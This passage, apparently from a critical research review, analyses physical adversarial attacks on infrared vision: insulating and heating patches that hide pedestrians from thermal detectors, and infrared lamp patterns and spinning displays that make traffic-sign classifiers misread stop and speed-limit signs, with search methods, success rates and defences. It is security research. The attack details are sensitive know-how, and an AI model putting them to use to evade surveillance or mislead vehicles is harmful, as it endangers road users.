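| 4 blocks, 12% | 17.8% | 23.9% | 40.4% |
| 5 blocks, 14% | 36.1% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| 7 blocks, 16% | 64.6% | 88.4% | 89.9% |

Optimisation clearly helped when there were few small blocks. With more and larger ones, keeping them from overlapping worked just as well. Wei and colleagues conclude that their method beats random placement throughout, but the two lower rows don't support this.

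For the physical test, Wei and colleagues used 112 frames from eight videos. The success rate was 95.7% at 1 metre and 96.6% at 2 metres, then dropped to 36.0% at 3 metres and 31.0% at 4 metres. They attribute the drop to the camera's resolution of only 160 by 120, which made the blocks lose their shape. A better camera might extend the range, but few surveillance cameras film people from 2 metres away. The physical test didn't include randomly placed blocks, so it can't show how much the search contributed. Wei and colleagues also concede that the attack works poorly from other angles, because the body hides some of the blocks.

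### An insulating patch cut to shape

The aerogel patches by Xingxing Wei and colleagues, a different group, give the optimiser much more freedom over the outline. Since the camera records every covered point in nearly the same grey, g, the attacker only has to decide which points to cover. A mask M holds this decision, with the value 1 for a covered pixel and 0 for an uncovered one. The attacked picture is

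x′(p) = (1 − M(p)) · x(p) + M(p) · g

This is a white-box attack. The optimiser starts with random mask values between 0 and 1 on the person's body. It then computes how a small change to each value would affect the detector's highest confidence score, and changes the mask accordingly. It repeats these last two steps until the score falls below the detection threshold and the patch is small enough.

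Left to itself, the gradient produces a scatter of grey dots that nobody could cut out of a sheet. Wei and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss:

L = highest confidence score + λ₁ · L_binary + λ₂ · L_agg

L_binary keeps the covered area small and pushes the larger mask values towards 1. L_agg, the aggregation term, favours masks in which covered pixels have covered neighbours. It uses a measure from network analysis, the local clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible links between a point's neighbours that exist.

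A pixel's eight neighbours form 28 possible pairs. Only 12 of these pairs touch, so a pixel deep inside a patch scores 12/28, or about 0.43. A pixel on a straight edge of the patch scores about half as much because the neighbours on one side are uncovered, and an isolated pixel scores 0. The optimiser adjusts the mask to raise the average score over the picture. Because the score changes smoothly with the mask values, one gradient can move, merge and reshape the covered areas together. The optimiser also multiplies the gradient by a blurred copy of the mask, which helps to remove stray pixels.

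Making the patch easy to cut out reduced the attack's success rate only slightly. With the attack loss alone, the success rate on edited pictures was 100%, but the mask looked like a QR code. Adding L_binary lowered the rate to 99.60%, and adding L_agg lowered it to 93.60%. The mean aggregation rose from 0.0057 to 0.4651. The latter is slightly above the maximum of the published formula, so Wei and colleagues probably scaled it differently.

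They also tested shape and place separately. The optimised shape in random places succeeded 59.68% of the time, while squares, triangles and other standard shapes in the optimised place succeeded 54.16% of the time. Standard shapes in random places never worked. Restricting either shape or place therefore weakens even a hiding attack considerably, which gives some support to the explanation by Zimmer and colleagues. Restricting the patch to a compact shape that someone can cut out weakens the attack much less.

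All these tests used YOLOv3, retrained on the FLIR pictures. The patch lowered its AP from 100% to 12.05%, while the bulb pattern lowered it to 35.88% and the 2022 clothing pattern to 12.30%. In the HOTCOLD study, the same two patterns left YOLOv5 with an AP of 85.3% and 70.7%, respectively. The studies used different detectors and test pictures, and the large gaps between their results show that a ranking from one paper may not hold in another.

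In the physical tests, a pedestrian wore the patch while the camera recorded about 200 frames per condition. Unless the table lists a different setup, the pedestrian stood indoors, facing the camera from 4 metres away.

| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 94.67% |
| Turned by 10 degrees | 92.04% |
| Turned by 20 degrees | 89.05% |
| Turned by 30 degrees | 83.38% |
| 6 metres away | 77.25% |
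| Sitting | 76.70% |
| Outdoors | 87.70% |

These are good results for a single patch, though 20 seconds of video of a person who barely moves is a narrow test. Wei and colleagues suggest that six patches around the body could cover every direction, but they didn't test this. They also attacked a vehicle detector for aerial images and succeeded in 696 of 750 frames.

They needed about half an hour to make a patch, and estimate that the 2022 clothing took 10 hours. Going by Zhu and colleagues' own later account, the difference is much larger. But the optimiser designs a new patch for each picture, while the clothing pattern only had to be designed once.

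### Blocks, curves, ellipses and grids

Chengyin Hu and various colleagues tried other shapes, all in a black-box setting and mostly with cold patches inside the clothing. In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the pattern is a set of rectangles, each of which can have its own position, length and angle and be hot or cold. The search uses differential evolution, which takes one candidate, adds part of the difference between two others, mixes in some values from the previous generation, and keeps the result only if it lowers the detector's score.

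Hu and Shi replaced the blocks with two Bézier curves, which designers also use to draw letters. Three points define each curve:

B(t) = (1 − t)² · P₀ + 2t(1 − t) · P₁ + t² · P₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from P₀ to P₂ and bends towards P₁. Two curves have six points, so 12 adjustable values. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses even simpler patterns: two straight lines, a triangle or an ellipse. An ellipse takes only four values, two for its centre and two for the lengths of its axes.

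In *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid*, Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi (2024) used a genetic algorithm to switch each of 64 grid squares on or off, then repeated the pattern around the clothing, much as Zhu and colleagues had repeated their tile.

The table compares these patterns. The first three columns of figures are for YOLOv3, and "queries" is the average number of queries per picture. DETR is a detector built on a transformer, a type of network that relates each part of a picture to all the others.

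| Pattern | Success on edited pictures | Queries | Success in physical tests | Success against DETR, edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven blocks | 49.2% | 473 | about 87% | 32.1% |
| Two curves | 94.8% | 68 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Two lines | 93.1% | 72 | 61.1% | 42.4% |
| Triangle | 86.8% | 113 | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Ellipse | 100% | 2.6 | 96.2% | 58.6% |
| Grid | 80.0% | 118 | 91.9% | 6.1% |

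Not all of these gains come from the search. Seven blocks in random places already succeeded 44.6% of the time on edited pictures, so optimisation added less than five percentage points. The search for an ellipse ends after two or three queries, which means almost any ellipse on the body would work. Hu and Shi's comparison of shapes also supports this. In their table, a circle succeeds 97.2% of the time and needs only 21 queries, although they call their curves the most effective shape.

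One possible reason is that an ellipse covers more of the body. In the physical tests, it used 12 cold patches, while the lines used 8 and the triangle 10. But area can't be the whole explanation, because in the same study a HOTCOLD layout with 14 patches succeeded only 51.6% of the time, and adding a triangle to the ellipse lowered the success rate from 96.2% to 46.6%. The ellipse also worked less well than lines or triangles against most of the vehicle detectors.

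These query counts cast doubt on Zimmer and colleagues' claim that earlier attacks need heavy optimisation. An attacker who only wants to hide a person from YOLOv3 may need fewer than a hundred queries per image, even though the pattern must stay on the body and have a single brightness. The counts don't show how many queries a targeted attack would need.

The success rates on edited pictures also need careful interpretation, because the optimiser designed a separate pattern for each picture. A rate of 94.8% means that, for nearly every photo, it found a pair of curves that worked, which doesn't show that any single pair would hide nearly everyone, or even the same person in the next frame. The physical tests are closer to what an attacker would face, since the wearer keeps the same pattern while the distance or angle changes.

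Physical results can be uneven. The curves' success rate was 58.4% at 4.8 metres, 28.3% at 5.4 metres and 100% at 7.8 metres. The blocks succeeded every time from all seven angles tested at 3.8 metres, but in only 40.8% of cases from one angle at 5.4 metres. The grid did best over long distances. Tiliwalidi and colleagues tested it from 12 directions at 6 to 11 metres. It succeeded in about 88% of cases at 11 metres, where Zhu and colleagues' coat would probably have failed, and its lowest rate for any of the 72 combinations of direction and distance was 49.3%.

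Both the blocks and the grid did better in physical tests than on edited pictures, the reverse of what usually happens. Hu and Shi saw the same reversal when they tried their curves on other detectors. They suggest it happened because their physical scenes had plain backgrounds and similar-looking people, whereas the FLIR pictures show busy streets. If so, the success rates in physical tests probably overstate how well these patterns would work on a street.

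Lowering the detection threshold could reveal some of the hidden people, as it could with Zhu and colleagues' coat. From 8.6 metres and one angle, the blocks had a success rate of 86.4%, yet the detector's AP was 100%. Both can be true only if the detector still found the wearer but gave the box a score below the threshold.

### DETR and retrained detectors

DETR resisted most of these patterns better than other detectors did. The HOTCOLD blocks succeeded against it only 4.5% of the time, and the search for a grid pattern usually reached its limit of about 500 queries without finding one that worked. The ellipse, however, still hid more than half the people from DETR. Because of that result, and because the evidence comes from only one transformer-based detector, it doesn't support the suggestion in several of the papers that transformers are more robust in general.

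Adversarial training helped against all four patterns with results in the table. The HOTCOLD results are in AP, where higher is better for the defender, while the others are attack success rates. All the results are for edited pictures.

| Pattern | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| HOTCOLD blocks (AP under attack) | 43.0% | 91.6% |
| Insulating patch (success rate) | 93.6% | 64.6% |
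| Seven blocks (success rate) | 49.2% | 14.9% |
| Two curves (success rate) | 94.8% | 39.6% |

For the seven blocks and the curves, the researchers retrained the detector on random patterns, so a defender wouldn't need to know the attacker's design. They then ran the search again on the retrained detector. This is a harder test than the one for Zhu and colleagues' coat, whose pattern stayed the same. After retraining, the search for blocks took about 902 queries per picture, up from 473. But the defender still needs to guess the kind of shape. None of these tests checked whether a detector trained on random curves would also recognise someone wearing an ellipse or a grid.

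Other defences were less effective. Smoothing the picture lowered the insulating patch's success rate only to 85.6%, because smoothing hardly changes a patch of uniform grey. Hu and Shi also painted over the curves with a grey close to that of a human body, which cut the success rate to 48.3%. But they gave the program the curves' exact positions, which a real defender would have to find first.

### One pattern for many people

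An attacker who needs a new pattern for each picture has to know in advance roughly how the camera will record the wearer. The HOTCOLD search, at least as published, avoids this because it runs through a whole set of pictures and returns one layout. Hu and Shi seem to have run it separately for each picture when they compared it with their curves, so their 37.3% for HOTCOLD and the original 40.4% come from different tasks.

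*AdvDisplay* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also optimised one pattern for many people, but used a device that can show more than two brightness levels. The device is an array of thermoelectric coolers, small plates that cool or heat up depending on the direction of the current. Sensors measure each plate's temperature, and a controller adjusts the current until the plate reaches the chosen value. Li and colleagues argue that most earlier attacks offered only two or three levels of radiation, which left the optimiser too few patterns to search.

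Their loss has three parts:

L = average objectness score + λ₁ · L_ht + λ₂ · L_ep

The first part averages over all the pedestrians in the data. L_ht penalises temperature differences between neighbouring plates, because heat flowing from the warmer to the cooler one blurs the pattern. L_ep adds up each plate's difference from the surrounding temperature, which keeps down the power the device needs. Optimisation therefore leads to smooth, mild patterns unless a sharp contrast lowers the detector's score enough to outweigh these two penalties.

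The search uses another black-box method, covariance matrix adaptation. It draws random temperature patterns from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best, and then shifts and stretches the distribution so that the next patterns resemble them. This is how it learns which plates should change together.

Li and colleagues report that the display fools detectors more often than earlier methods. It needs a power supply, but it can switch to a new pattern if the old one fails, whereas someone wearing paste or aerogel has to start again. Although the temperature of each plate can be adjusted, Li and colleagues only tried to hide people.

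*Thermal Topology Collapse*, published in March 2026, returned to passive cold patches, this time with one design for all wearers. It reports a success rate of 92.59% in physical tests, almost the same as the grid's 91.86%. The tests were separate, so the difference doesn't show which pattern is better. However, the new pattern doesn't need to be optimised for each wearer. The paper's claim to present the first universal physical attack in infrared is doubtful, because both the HOTCOLD procedure and the display had already used one pattern for many pictures.

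### Fooling visible and thermal cameras together

Most of the patterns described so far would fail against systems that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, because the attack has to work in both images. Paste under a jacket doesn't change the visible image, and a printed pattern hardly changes the thermal one.

Li and colleagues mention two approaches. The first extends insulating patches to both visible and thermal cameras. Shape is a natural thing to optimise here, because a patch's outline can appear in both pictures while its colour appears only in the visible one. The second, by Kim, Yu and Ro (2023), targets a multispectral detector, which analyses visible and thermal pictures together. It uses films that emit different amounts of heat radiation, giving the attacker three levels instead of two.

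Patches of this kind lack the main advantage of hidden paste. If an ordinary camera can record the patch clearly enough for the attack to work, a passer-by can see it too.

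## Infrared patterns projected or displayed on traffic signs

A patch of aerogel gives an attacker two brightness levels, covered and uncovered. The pattern that Zimmer and colleagues project onto traffic signs also has only two levels, but it covers the whole sign, and they used it to cause specific errors that they chose. In June 2026, Kühr and colleagues reported a spinning infrared display that is placed in front of the sign.

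### A pattern made of shadows

An infrared projector could draw almost any pattern on a sign, but Zimmer and colleagues estimate that one costs tens of thousands of dollars. They imitate it by shining an infrared lamp through a transparent film with printed squares. Each square casts a shadow on the sign, and the rest of the sign receives infrared light. People see an ordinary sign, while a camera without an infrared cut filter records a sign covered in small squares.

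In most of their simulations, the picture of the sign is 32 by 32 pixels and each square is 2 pixels wide, which gives 256 possible positions. A pattern usually has 192 squares, so about three quarters of the grid stays in shadow. If the mask P is 1 at a shaded pixel and 0 at a lit one, the attacked picture is

x′(p) = P(p) · x(p) + (1 − P(p)) · IR(x)(p)

Shaded pixels keep their normal values, while lit pixels get theirs from the colour model, IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c · VIS_r, which adds a share of a pixel's normal red value to each of its channels.

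Suppose ρ for the red channel is 0.8. Under the lamp, a white area with a red value of 100 rises to 180, while a black digit with a red value of 10 rises only to 18. A shadow on the white area is therefore 80 levels darker than its surroundings, but a shadow on the digit is only 8 levels darker. The attacker can draw on the white and red parts of a sign but hardly at all on the black parts.

The factor ρ shrinks in brighter surroundings because the camera adjusts its exposure. If the ambient light doubles, the camera collects light for about half as long, so the sign looks as bright as before. The lamp's output stays the same, so the camera collects only about half as much of its light. By this reasoning, four times the ambient light would cut ρ from 0.8 to about 0.2, and the contrast on the white area from 80 levels to 20. Zimmer and colleagues adjusted the pictures to the same average lightness,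 then fitted curves to their measurements rather than assuming this rule.

To check the model, they ran their attack on photographs of signs under a real infrared lamp and on simulated versions. It succeeded on all the real photographs, after an average of 11 to 42 queries depending on the number of squares. On the simulated versions it succeeded 88% to 94% of the time and needed 77 to 164 queries. They call the simulation a "tight worst-case emulation". It does seem to understate how well the attack works, but it is not tight, because the attack needed several times as many queries on the simulated versions. Their dataset also has only 50 photographs with the lamp on.

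### A search that makes smaller and smaller changes

The search is a black-box method and works like this:

1. The program places the squares at random and queries the classifier.
2. It removes some of the squares at random and puts the same number in new random places.
3. It queries the classifier again and keeps the new pattern only if the margin loss has fallen.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the loss is below zero or it has used up its queries, usually 1,000.

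With k squares and a limit of Q queries, the number of squares that it moves in round i is

k(i) = (k/2) · (2/k)^(i/Q), rounded up

With 192 squares and 1,000 queries, the program moves 96 squares at first, 10 halfway through and one at the end, so that it finds a promising arrangement early and then refines it.

Zimmer and colleagues compared this search with three well-known alternatives on untargeted attacks at 10 lux, which is nearly dark. Their search succeeded 90.6% of the time on average, a genetic algorithm 88.8%, an evolution strategy 87.2% and a particle swarm 86.4%, so the choice of method made little difference. A single random pattern, with no search, caused an error 45.4% of the time, so an attacker who accepts any wrong class needs little skill in this setting.

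### Choosing the wrong class

For the targeted attacks, Zimmer and colleagues chose errors that could be dangerous on the road. They tried to get speed limit signs misread as the lowest limit, which could make a car brake, or as the highest, which could make it accelerate. They also tried to get stop signs misread as each of eight speed limits. The table gives the success rates in simulation with 192 squares. The last row is for the detector YOLOv8 and signs from the Mapillary dataset, and all other rows are for German signs from the GTSRB dataset.

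| Goal | 10 lux | 2,000 lux | 3,000 lux | 4,000 lux | 5,000 lux | Queries at 10 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit to lowest | 96.10% | 92.48% | 81.43% | 41.05% | 4.67% | 128 |
| Speed limit to highest | 99.90% | 99.58% | 95.94% | 62.71% | 10.42% | 28 |
| Stop to a speed limit | 76.42% | 69.17% | 57.17% | 15.08% | 1.25% | 376 |
| Any wrong class | 95.07% | 93.58% | 89.02% | 67.91% | 28.56% | 68 |
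| Hiding | 100% | 100% | 99.16% | 95.40% | 84.52% | 3 |

At 10 lux, the attack that aims for the highest speed limit succeeds more often than the untargeted attack and needs fewer queries, but the two are tested on different signs. On the same signs, the untargeted attack should succeed at least as often, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The untargeted attack covers all 43 kinds of sign, however, and some of them must be harder to alter than speed limits. The table therefore doesn't directly show how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker chooses the class.

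Stop signs allow a fairer comparison of untargeted and targeted attacks. Zimmer and colleagues also attacked 100 stop signs at 120 lux to compare their method with SLAP, a 2021 attack that projects visible light. This test was apparently untargeted, and their method succeeded every time, after an average of 2.4 queries. Getting a stop sign classified as a chosen speed limit took an average of 376 queries, about 150 times as many, and still failed in almost a quarter of cases, even though the setting was darker, which favoured the attacker. That average seems to count each failed search as 1,000 queries. If so, the successful searches took about 184 on average.

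The 99.90% for the highest speed limit is weaker evidence of control than it appears. After 28 queries, the search is still moving more than 80 of the 192 squares at a time, which is little more than trying random patterns. The classifier may tend to output the highest limit whenever squares cover a speed limit sign. Counting how often random patterns produce each class would have tested this, but Zimmer and colleagues report random patterns only for untargeted and hiding attacks. The stop sign results are more convincing because the attacker had to reach eight different classes from a sign that resembles none of them.

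Success also varied between pairs of speed limits. At 2,000 lux, turning 70 km/h into 20 km/h worked 99.33% of the time, and turning 60 km/h into 20 km/h 81.33%. Zimmer and colleagues also turned priority road signs into yield, roadworks and speed limit signs, with success rates of up to 98%. Starting from yield signs, they reached 85%. American signs from the LISA dataset were easier to alter. At 10 lux, the three targeted attacks succeeded 100%, 100% and 98.49% of the time. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset's smaller number of classes.

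### Less contrast, fewer squares

Bright surroundings weaken the targeted attacks first. At 5,000 lux, hiding a sign still works most of the time, while getting a stop sign classified as a chosen speed limit almost never does. The hiding results come from a different network and dataset, but the untargeted attack on the GTSRB classifier also weakens less than the targeted ones. The brightest setting in the simulation is still dimmer than a road usually is at midday.

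Zimmer and colleagues also varied the number of squares at 2,000 lux. With 16 squares instead of 192, the success rate for getting speed limit signs misread as the lowest limit fell from 92.48% to 57.14%. The rate fell from 69.17% to 59.08% for stop signs and from 93.58% to 86.88% for untargeted attacks. Hiding attacks still worked 98.33% of the time.

These results partly support their view that a small range of possible patterns prevents targeted attacks. Using fewer squares reduces the success of targeted attacks more than that of untargeted ones, but more than half of the targeted attempts still succeeded with 16 squares. The test also doesn't restrict the attacker's choice very much, because there are about 10²⁵ ways to arrange 16 squares on a grid of 256. The lower success rates probably have more to do with the smaller area in shadow.

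More possible positions can even make the attack less successful. In another test, Zimmer and colleagues kept the shaded area at 768 pixels and changed the size of the squares. The attack on speed limits succeeded 96.1% of the time with 256 possible positions, but only 87.0% of the time with 1,024 positions for smaller squares. That is about the same as with 64 positions for larger squares (87.1%). A search with a limited number of queries can't make use of every extra value it could adjust.

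### Printed patterns on real signs

For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues chose one pair of classes for each goal, such as 100 km/h to 30 km/h, and designed ten patterns for each pair. They used expectation over transformation and up to 2,500 queries, which took about four minutes per pattern. They tested the patterns in a basement, in a car park and from a car that started 30 metres from the sign.

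| Goal | Indoors | Outdoors | At 10 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit to lowest | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit to highest | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop to a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong class | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hiding | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

Each indoor and outdoor percentage is based on ten patterns, so 90% means that one pattern failed. The driving results are percentages of video frames. Zimmer and colleagues mention a video of 163 frames with one error, which matches the 99.4% in the table. They also list 1,158 attacked frames from the moving car, or about 116 for each of the ten combinations of goal and speed. Each driving result therefore probably comes from one drive or very few.

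Before adding the squares, they checked that the classifier still recognised the sign under the plain infrared lamp, which rules out the lamp alone as the cause of the errors. They report no test with random squares on a real sign, so it remains uncertain how much the search contributes outside the simulation.

The patterns worked from most camera positions. Zimmer and colleagues tested 17 positions between 4 and 9 metres from the sign, and the patterns for the highest speed limit succeeded about 91% of the time on average. The rate dropped to 50% at one steep angle and to 60–70% at three positions where the lamp's reflection was more prominent. With a second type of camera, nine of ten patterns for the lowest speed limit worked. Car headlights made no significant difference, because regulations limit how much light they can shine on a sign two metres above the road.

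The tests took place at about 1,000 lux, both indoors and outdoors. This is almost the same light level as in the daytime tests of the infrared laser, so it is again unclear whether the attack would work on sunny days. The abstract's claim of success "across bright lighting conditions" therefore overstates the physical results.

Zimmer and colleagues also tested only one pair of signs for each goal, which doesn't show that an attacker could choose any class. Outdoors, they got a yield sign classified as a priority road sign only 70% of the time. Still, these results are much better for a targeted attacker than those of Sato and colleagues, whose laser often produced a different wrong class from the one in their simulation.

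### How fair was the comparison with earlier attacks?

Zimmer and colleagues report that their method succeeded 95.07% of the time, compared with 82.6% for HOTCOLD Block and 74.6% for the insulating patch with a learned shape. The last two figures are for adapted versions of those attacks. The originals were designed to hide people from thermal detectors, so Zimmer and colleagues kept only the way each one generates shapes. They applied the shapes to traffic signs using their own near-infrared colour model at 10 lux, and replaced the original goals with their own loss.

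This is a reasonable way to compare shapes, but it favors the grid of squares, which suits a lamp that lights a whole sign. The other two methods produce compact shapes because people have to cut them out or wear them. Zimmer and colleagues also don't state how much of the sign the other patterns covered.

The query limits may also have differed. The table lists exactly 200 queries for both earlier methods, whereas the search for squares could use up to 1,000 and used 68 on average. This difference probably didn't matter much, because successful searches took only about 20 queries if failed ones again count as 1,000. The query count also means little for the insulating patch, since that method uses the network's gradient.

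A larger problem is that the comparison was untargeted. Zimmer and colleagues claim that earlier attacks couldn't choose which error the model made, but their comparison shows only that compact shapes cause fewer errors of any kind. They already had both shape generators running and could have switched to a targeted loss to test whether compact shapes can make the model predict a chosen class.

Zimmer and colleagues left out the laser attack because they couldn't obtain its source code. They never measured it, although they name it as an example of an attack too limited to target specific classes.

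### Transfer to other classifiers

Zimmer and colleagues tested transfer in simulation with four classifiers, from a simple network with 16.5 million weights to one with 88.5 million. The rows of the table show which classifier they used to design the pattern, and the columns show which one they attacked.

| Designed on | Simple CNN | ResNet-50 | Swin Transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
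| Simple CNN | 95.16% | 74.88% | 57.77% | 57.58% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.07% | 97.58% | 55.81% | 56.37% |
| Swin Transformer | 72.56% | 75.63% | 97.12% | 66.98% |
| ConvNeXt | 72.84% | 77.40% | 68.84% | 97.21% |

For this test, the search used all 1,000 queries instead of stopping at the first success, which makes a pattern more robust. The transfer rates are still well below the rates for the original classifier. They are also hard to interpret without a control, because random squares caused errors in nearly half of the pictures in the earlier test. Hiding attacks transferred better, at about 93% between two detectors.

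All these transfer results are for untargeted attacks, but Zimmer and colleagues cite them to argue that an attacker doesn't need to interact with the vehicle's classifier. This doesn't follow for targeted attacks, since a pattern that fools a second classifier may produce a different wrong class. Similarly, impersonation transferred less well than dodging with Cohen and Sharif's near-infrared glasses.

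### Smoothing, retraining and counting shapes

Zimmer and colleagues first tried existing defences. Local smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, lowered the attack's success rate from 95.16% to 61.77%. A version that uses a larger region lowered it to 67.72%. Smoothing removes isolated specks well, but with three quarters of the grid in shadow, many squares join into larger areas, which probably explains why so much of the pattern survives. Smoothing also blurs the sign, and the classifier's accuracy on clean signs fell from 98.76% to about 96%.

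Adversarial training lowered the success rate to 62.89% with almost no loss of accuracy. Zimmer and colleagues cite a 2015 method that trains on small changes to individual pixels, but they don't state whether they used infrared patterns instead. If they trained only on pixel changes, the weak result is unsurprising. According to their instructions for repeating the experiments, they tested the retrained network against patterns from an earlier run. An attacker who searched for new patterns using the retrained network might succeed more often.

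Their own defence counts the regions in an image using Segment Anything, a general-purpose network that outlines each one. An ordinary sign has a few, such as a border, a background and some digits, and the projected squares add many more. If the count exceeds a threshold, the software reports an attack.

With a still camera and a threshold of 22 shapes, the defence missed about 2% of the 400 attacked pictures and raised no false alarms on 54 clean ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, was 99%. In pictures from the moving car, the threshold had to drop to 9. The defence then missed 25.3% of the attacked frames and wrongly flagged about 3% of the clean ones, for an F1 score of 85%. Zimmer and colleagues call this a slight degradation and attribute it to distant signs, which are too small to divide into shapes reliably. Missing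 a quarter of the attacked frames instead of 2% seems more than slight, although a car that films a sign many times could still detect the attack from some of the frames.

Both thresholds came from the pictures that Zimmer and colleagues used for the test, so the results would probably be worse on new pictures. A car would also need a rule for switching from one threshold to the other as it approaches a sign. An attacker who knew about the defence could use fewer squares. In simulation, 16 squares were often enough to cause the error the attacker chose, and nobody has tested whether the shape counter would detect them.

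Zimmer and colleagues also rejected, without testing it, a defence used in some systems, which check whether an object keeps the same class from frame to frame. They argue that this would hardly help, because their best targeted attack produced the wrong class in all but one of 163 frames. The argument is good for that drive but weaker for the stop sign at 30 km/h, where the attack failed to produce the chosen class in about 15% of frames.

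### A display that needs a long exposure

Kühr and colleagues' attack uses a small fan with infrared lamps on its blades. Its light goes straight to the camera, without first reflecting from the sign. Fans of this type exist in visible light as advertising displays and rely on persistence of vision, the effect that makes a fast-moving light look like a continuous shape. A camera has no such perception, but it adds up all the light that arrives during an exposure. If the blades complete a full turn in that time, the picture contains a whole disc:

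exposure time ≥ 1 / (turns per second)

When the fan turns 30 times per second, the camera's exposure has to last at least 33 milliseconds to capture a full turn. In bright daylight, a camera might use an exposure of one millisecond, so the fan would have to turn 1,000 times per second. Kühr and colleagues therefore limit the attack to dawn, night and other dim conditions. When the lamps are off, the spinning blades are nearly transparent, so people can still see the sign. The attacker can switch the lamps on remotely for a particular vehicle.

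The attacker chooses where the display goes and whether it shows a full disc or separate sectors. To find the best position, Kühr and colleagues paste photographs of the display onto a picture of the sign at every point of a grid, with random changes in brightness, size and perspective. They then count how many of these pictures the classifier gets wrong. Any wrong class counts, so the search is untargeted.

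They used two classifiers to choose the positions and recorded 30-second videos of a stop sign and a 30 km/h sign. The table gives the share of misclassified frames for a full disc 30 cm across.

| Sign and classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, ConvNeXt small | 40.69% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | 3.34% | 76.69% | 100% | 56.01% |
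| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | 4.05% | 83.52% | 100% | 100% |

Both classifiers recognised all of these signs with the lamps off. When the lamps were on, the attack usually worked better from further away, probably because a distant sign covers fewer pixels and the glare hides more of its detail. A car may therefore recognise the sign only when it is already close, and at 50 km/h it covers the last 5 metres in less than half a second.

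The disc's position mattered most at short range. When Kühr and colleagues deliberately put it in a poor place on the stop sign, it caused errors in less than 2% of frames at 5 metres. At 20 metres, it still fooled ConvNeXt small in 62.97% of frames and ResNet-50 in all of them.

They then ran the same videos through ten more networks, for a total of 12. With the stop sign and a full disc, none of the ten failed in more than 9% of frames at 5 metres. At 20 metres, eight of them failed in every frame, although one of those eight also made errors at that distance with the lamps off. The detector Faster R-CNN never failed with the full disc. For the speed limit sign, only networks trained on German signs could be tested, and the attack transferred well to them even at short range.

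In a driving test at up to 10 km/h in an indoor car park, a smaller display caused errors in 23% to 64% of frames for the two most resistant networks and in 58% to 98% for the other five. The test covered only the speed limit sign.

### Which errors the display causes

In the simulation, ResNet-50 mostly misclassified the attacked stop sign as a roadworks sign. In the test with a real sign, it mostly classified the sign as "no vehicles". Kühr and colleagues explain that their simulation doesn't target these labels, and that the real camera recorded the sign's red differently.

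The real errors were still fairly regular. In 13 of the 16 combinations of classifier, shape and distance for the stop sign, the most common wrong class was "no vehicles". The German sign with this meaning is a white disc inside a red ring, which resembles a bright disc in front of a red sign. So an attacker could expect this error with some confidence, much as infrared lamps in a model traffic light reliably produced a false red light. Because the display can change its shape, an attacker who wanted a different error could search for shapes that produce it, but Kühr and colleagues didn't try this.

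Colour made a large difference when a visible-light version of the display was placed in front of a stop sign. Blue, cyan and magenta discs caused an error in every frame at every distance, while red, green and yellow discs caused none at 5 metres. An infrared attacker can't choose among these colours.

### Detecting the magenta edge

Defenders can also look for the fixed colour. In Kühr and colleagues' camera, the middle of the disc is bright enough to saturate all three colour channels, so it looks white. Near the edge, red and blue are still close to their maximum but green is lower, which leaves a magenta fringe. Their software finds the saturated areas in a picture and reports an attack if very high red and blue values are more common around them than very high green values.

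They tested this on more than 180,000 images. It raised two false alarms on about 27,000 clean images, a much lower rate than the shape counter's. But the clean images came from the same test scenes, with the same two signs, so we can't infer from them how the software would react to sunsets, brake lights or neon signs.

The detection rate depended strongly on the setup. It was 98.89% for the stop sign at night and 79.25% for the same sign in the main tests, but only 55.45% for a 20 cm display in front of the speed limit sign. Another sensor may show infrared as a different colour, and the software would then need new rules.

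## Why the place and shape of the pattern were restricted

Zimmer and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier infrared attacks to restrictions on the pattern's place and shape. Nearly every published attack has such restrictions, but the restrictions vary a lot. In the table, "levels" is the number of brightness values the attacker can choose from at one point, including that of the untouched surface.

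| Attack | What carries the pattern | Where it may lie | Levels | Adjustable values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' cap | Spots of lamplight | Face | Many, fading outwards | 4 per spot |
| Wang and colleagues' glasses | Laser light in the lens | Set by the optics | Set by the optics | 1 (strength) |
| Cohen and Sharif's glasses | Printed greys | Eyeglass frame | About 140 | About 4,000 |
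| Niu and colleagues' clothing | Light and dark tape | Body, mostly without head, hands and feet | 2 | 26 body parts |
| Sato and colleagues' laser | One reflected spot | Sign | Many, set by power | 4 |
| Zhu and colleagues' board | Small bulbs | Board at the chest | One fixed glow | 2 per bulb |
| *Infrared Invisible Clothing* | Aerogel squares | Whole garment | 2 | Squares of one repeated tile |
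| Zhu and colleagues' coat | Aerogel patches | Set areas of the coat | 2 | 3 per patch |
| Wei and colleagues' blocks | Warming or cooling paste | Body | 2 per kind of paste | 23 for seven blocks |
| Wei and colleagues' patch | Cut insulation | Body | 2 | Every pixel on the body, if the shape stays compact |
| Li and colleagues' display | Heated and cooled plates | Board held by a person | Continuous | 81 temperatures |
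| Zimmer and colleagues' film | Shadows in lamplight | Whole sign | 2 | Which 192 of 256 squares to shade |
| Kühr and colleagues' fan | Spinning lamps | Disc in front of the sign | Lit or unlit | Position, and disc or sectors |

A small pattern can still have many adjustable values. The eyeglass frame is small but has thousands of adjustable points, while the bulb board covers much of the chest and lets the attacker choose only where each bulb goes.

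### Beams make compact spots

A lamp or laser on its own can't produce a detailed shape, because its lens gathers the light into a beam that leaves a compact spot on the face or sign. An attacker can move, resize or dim the spot, but would need a mask or projector to give it corners or holes.

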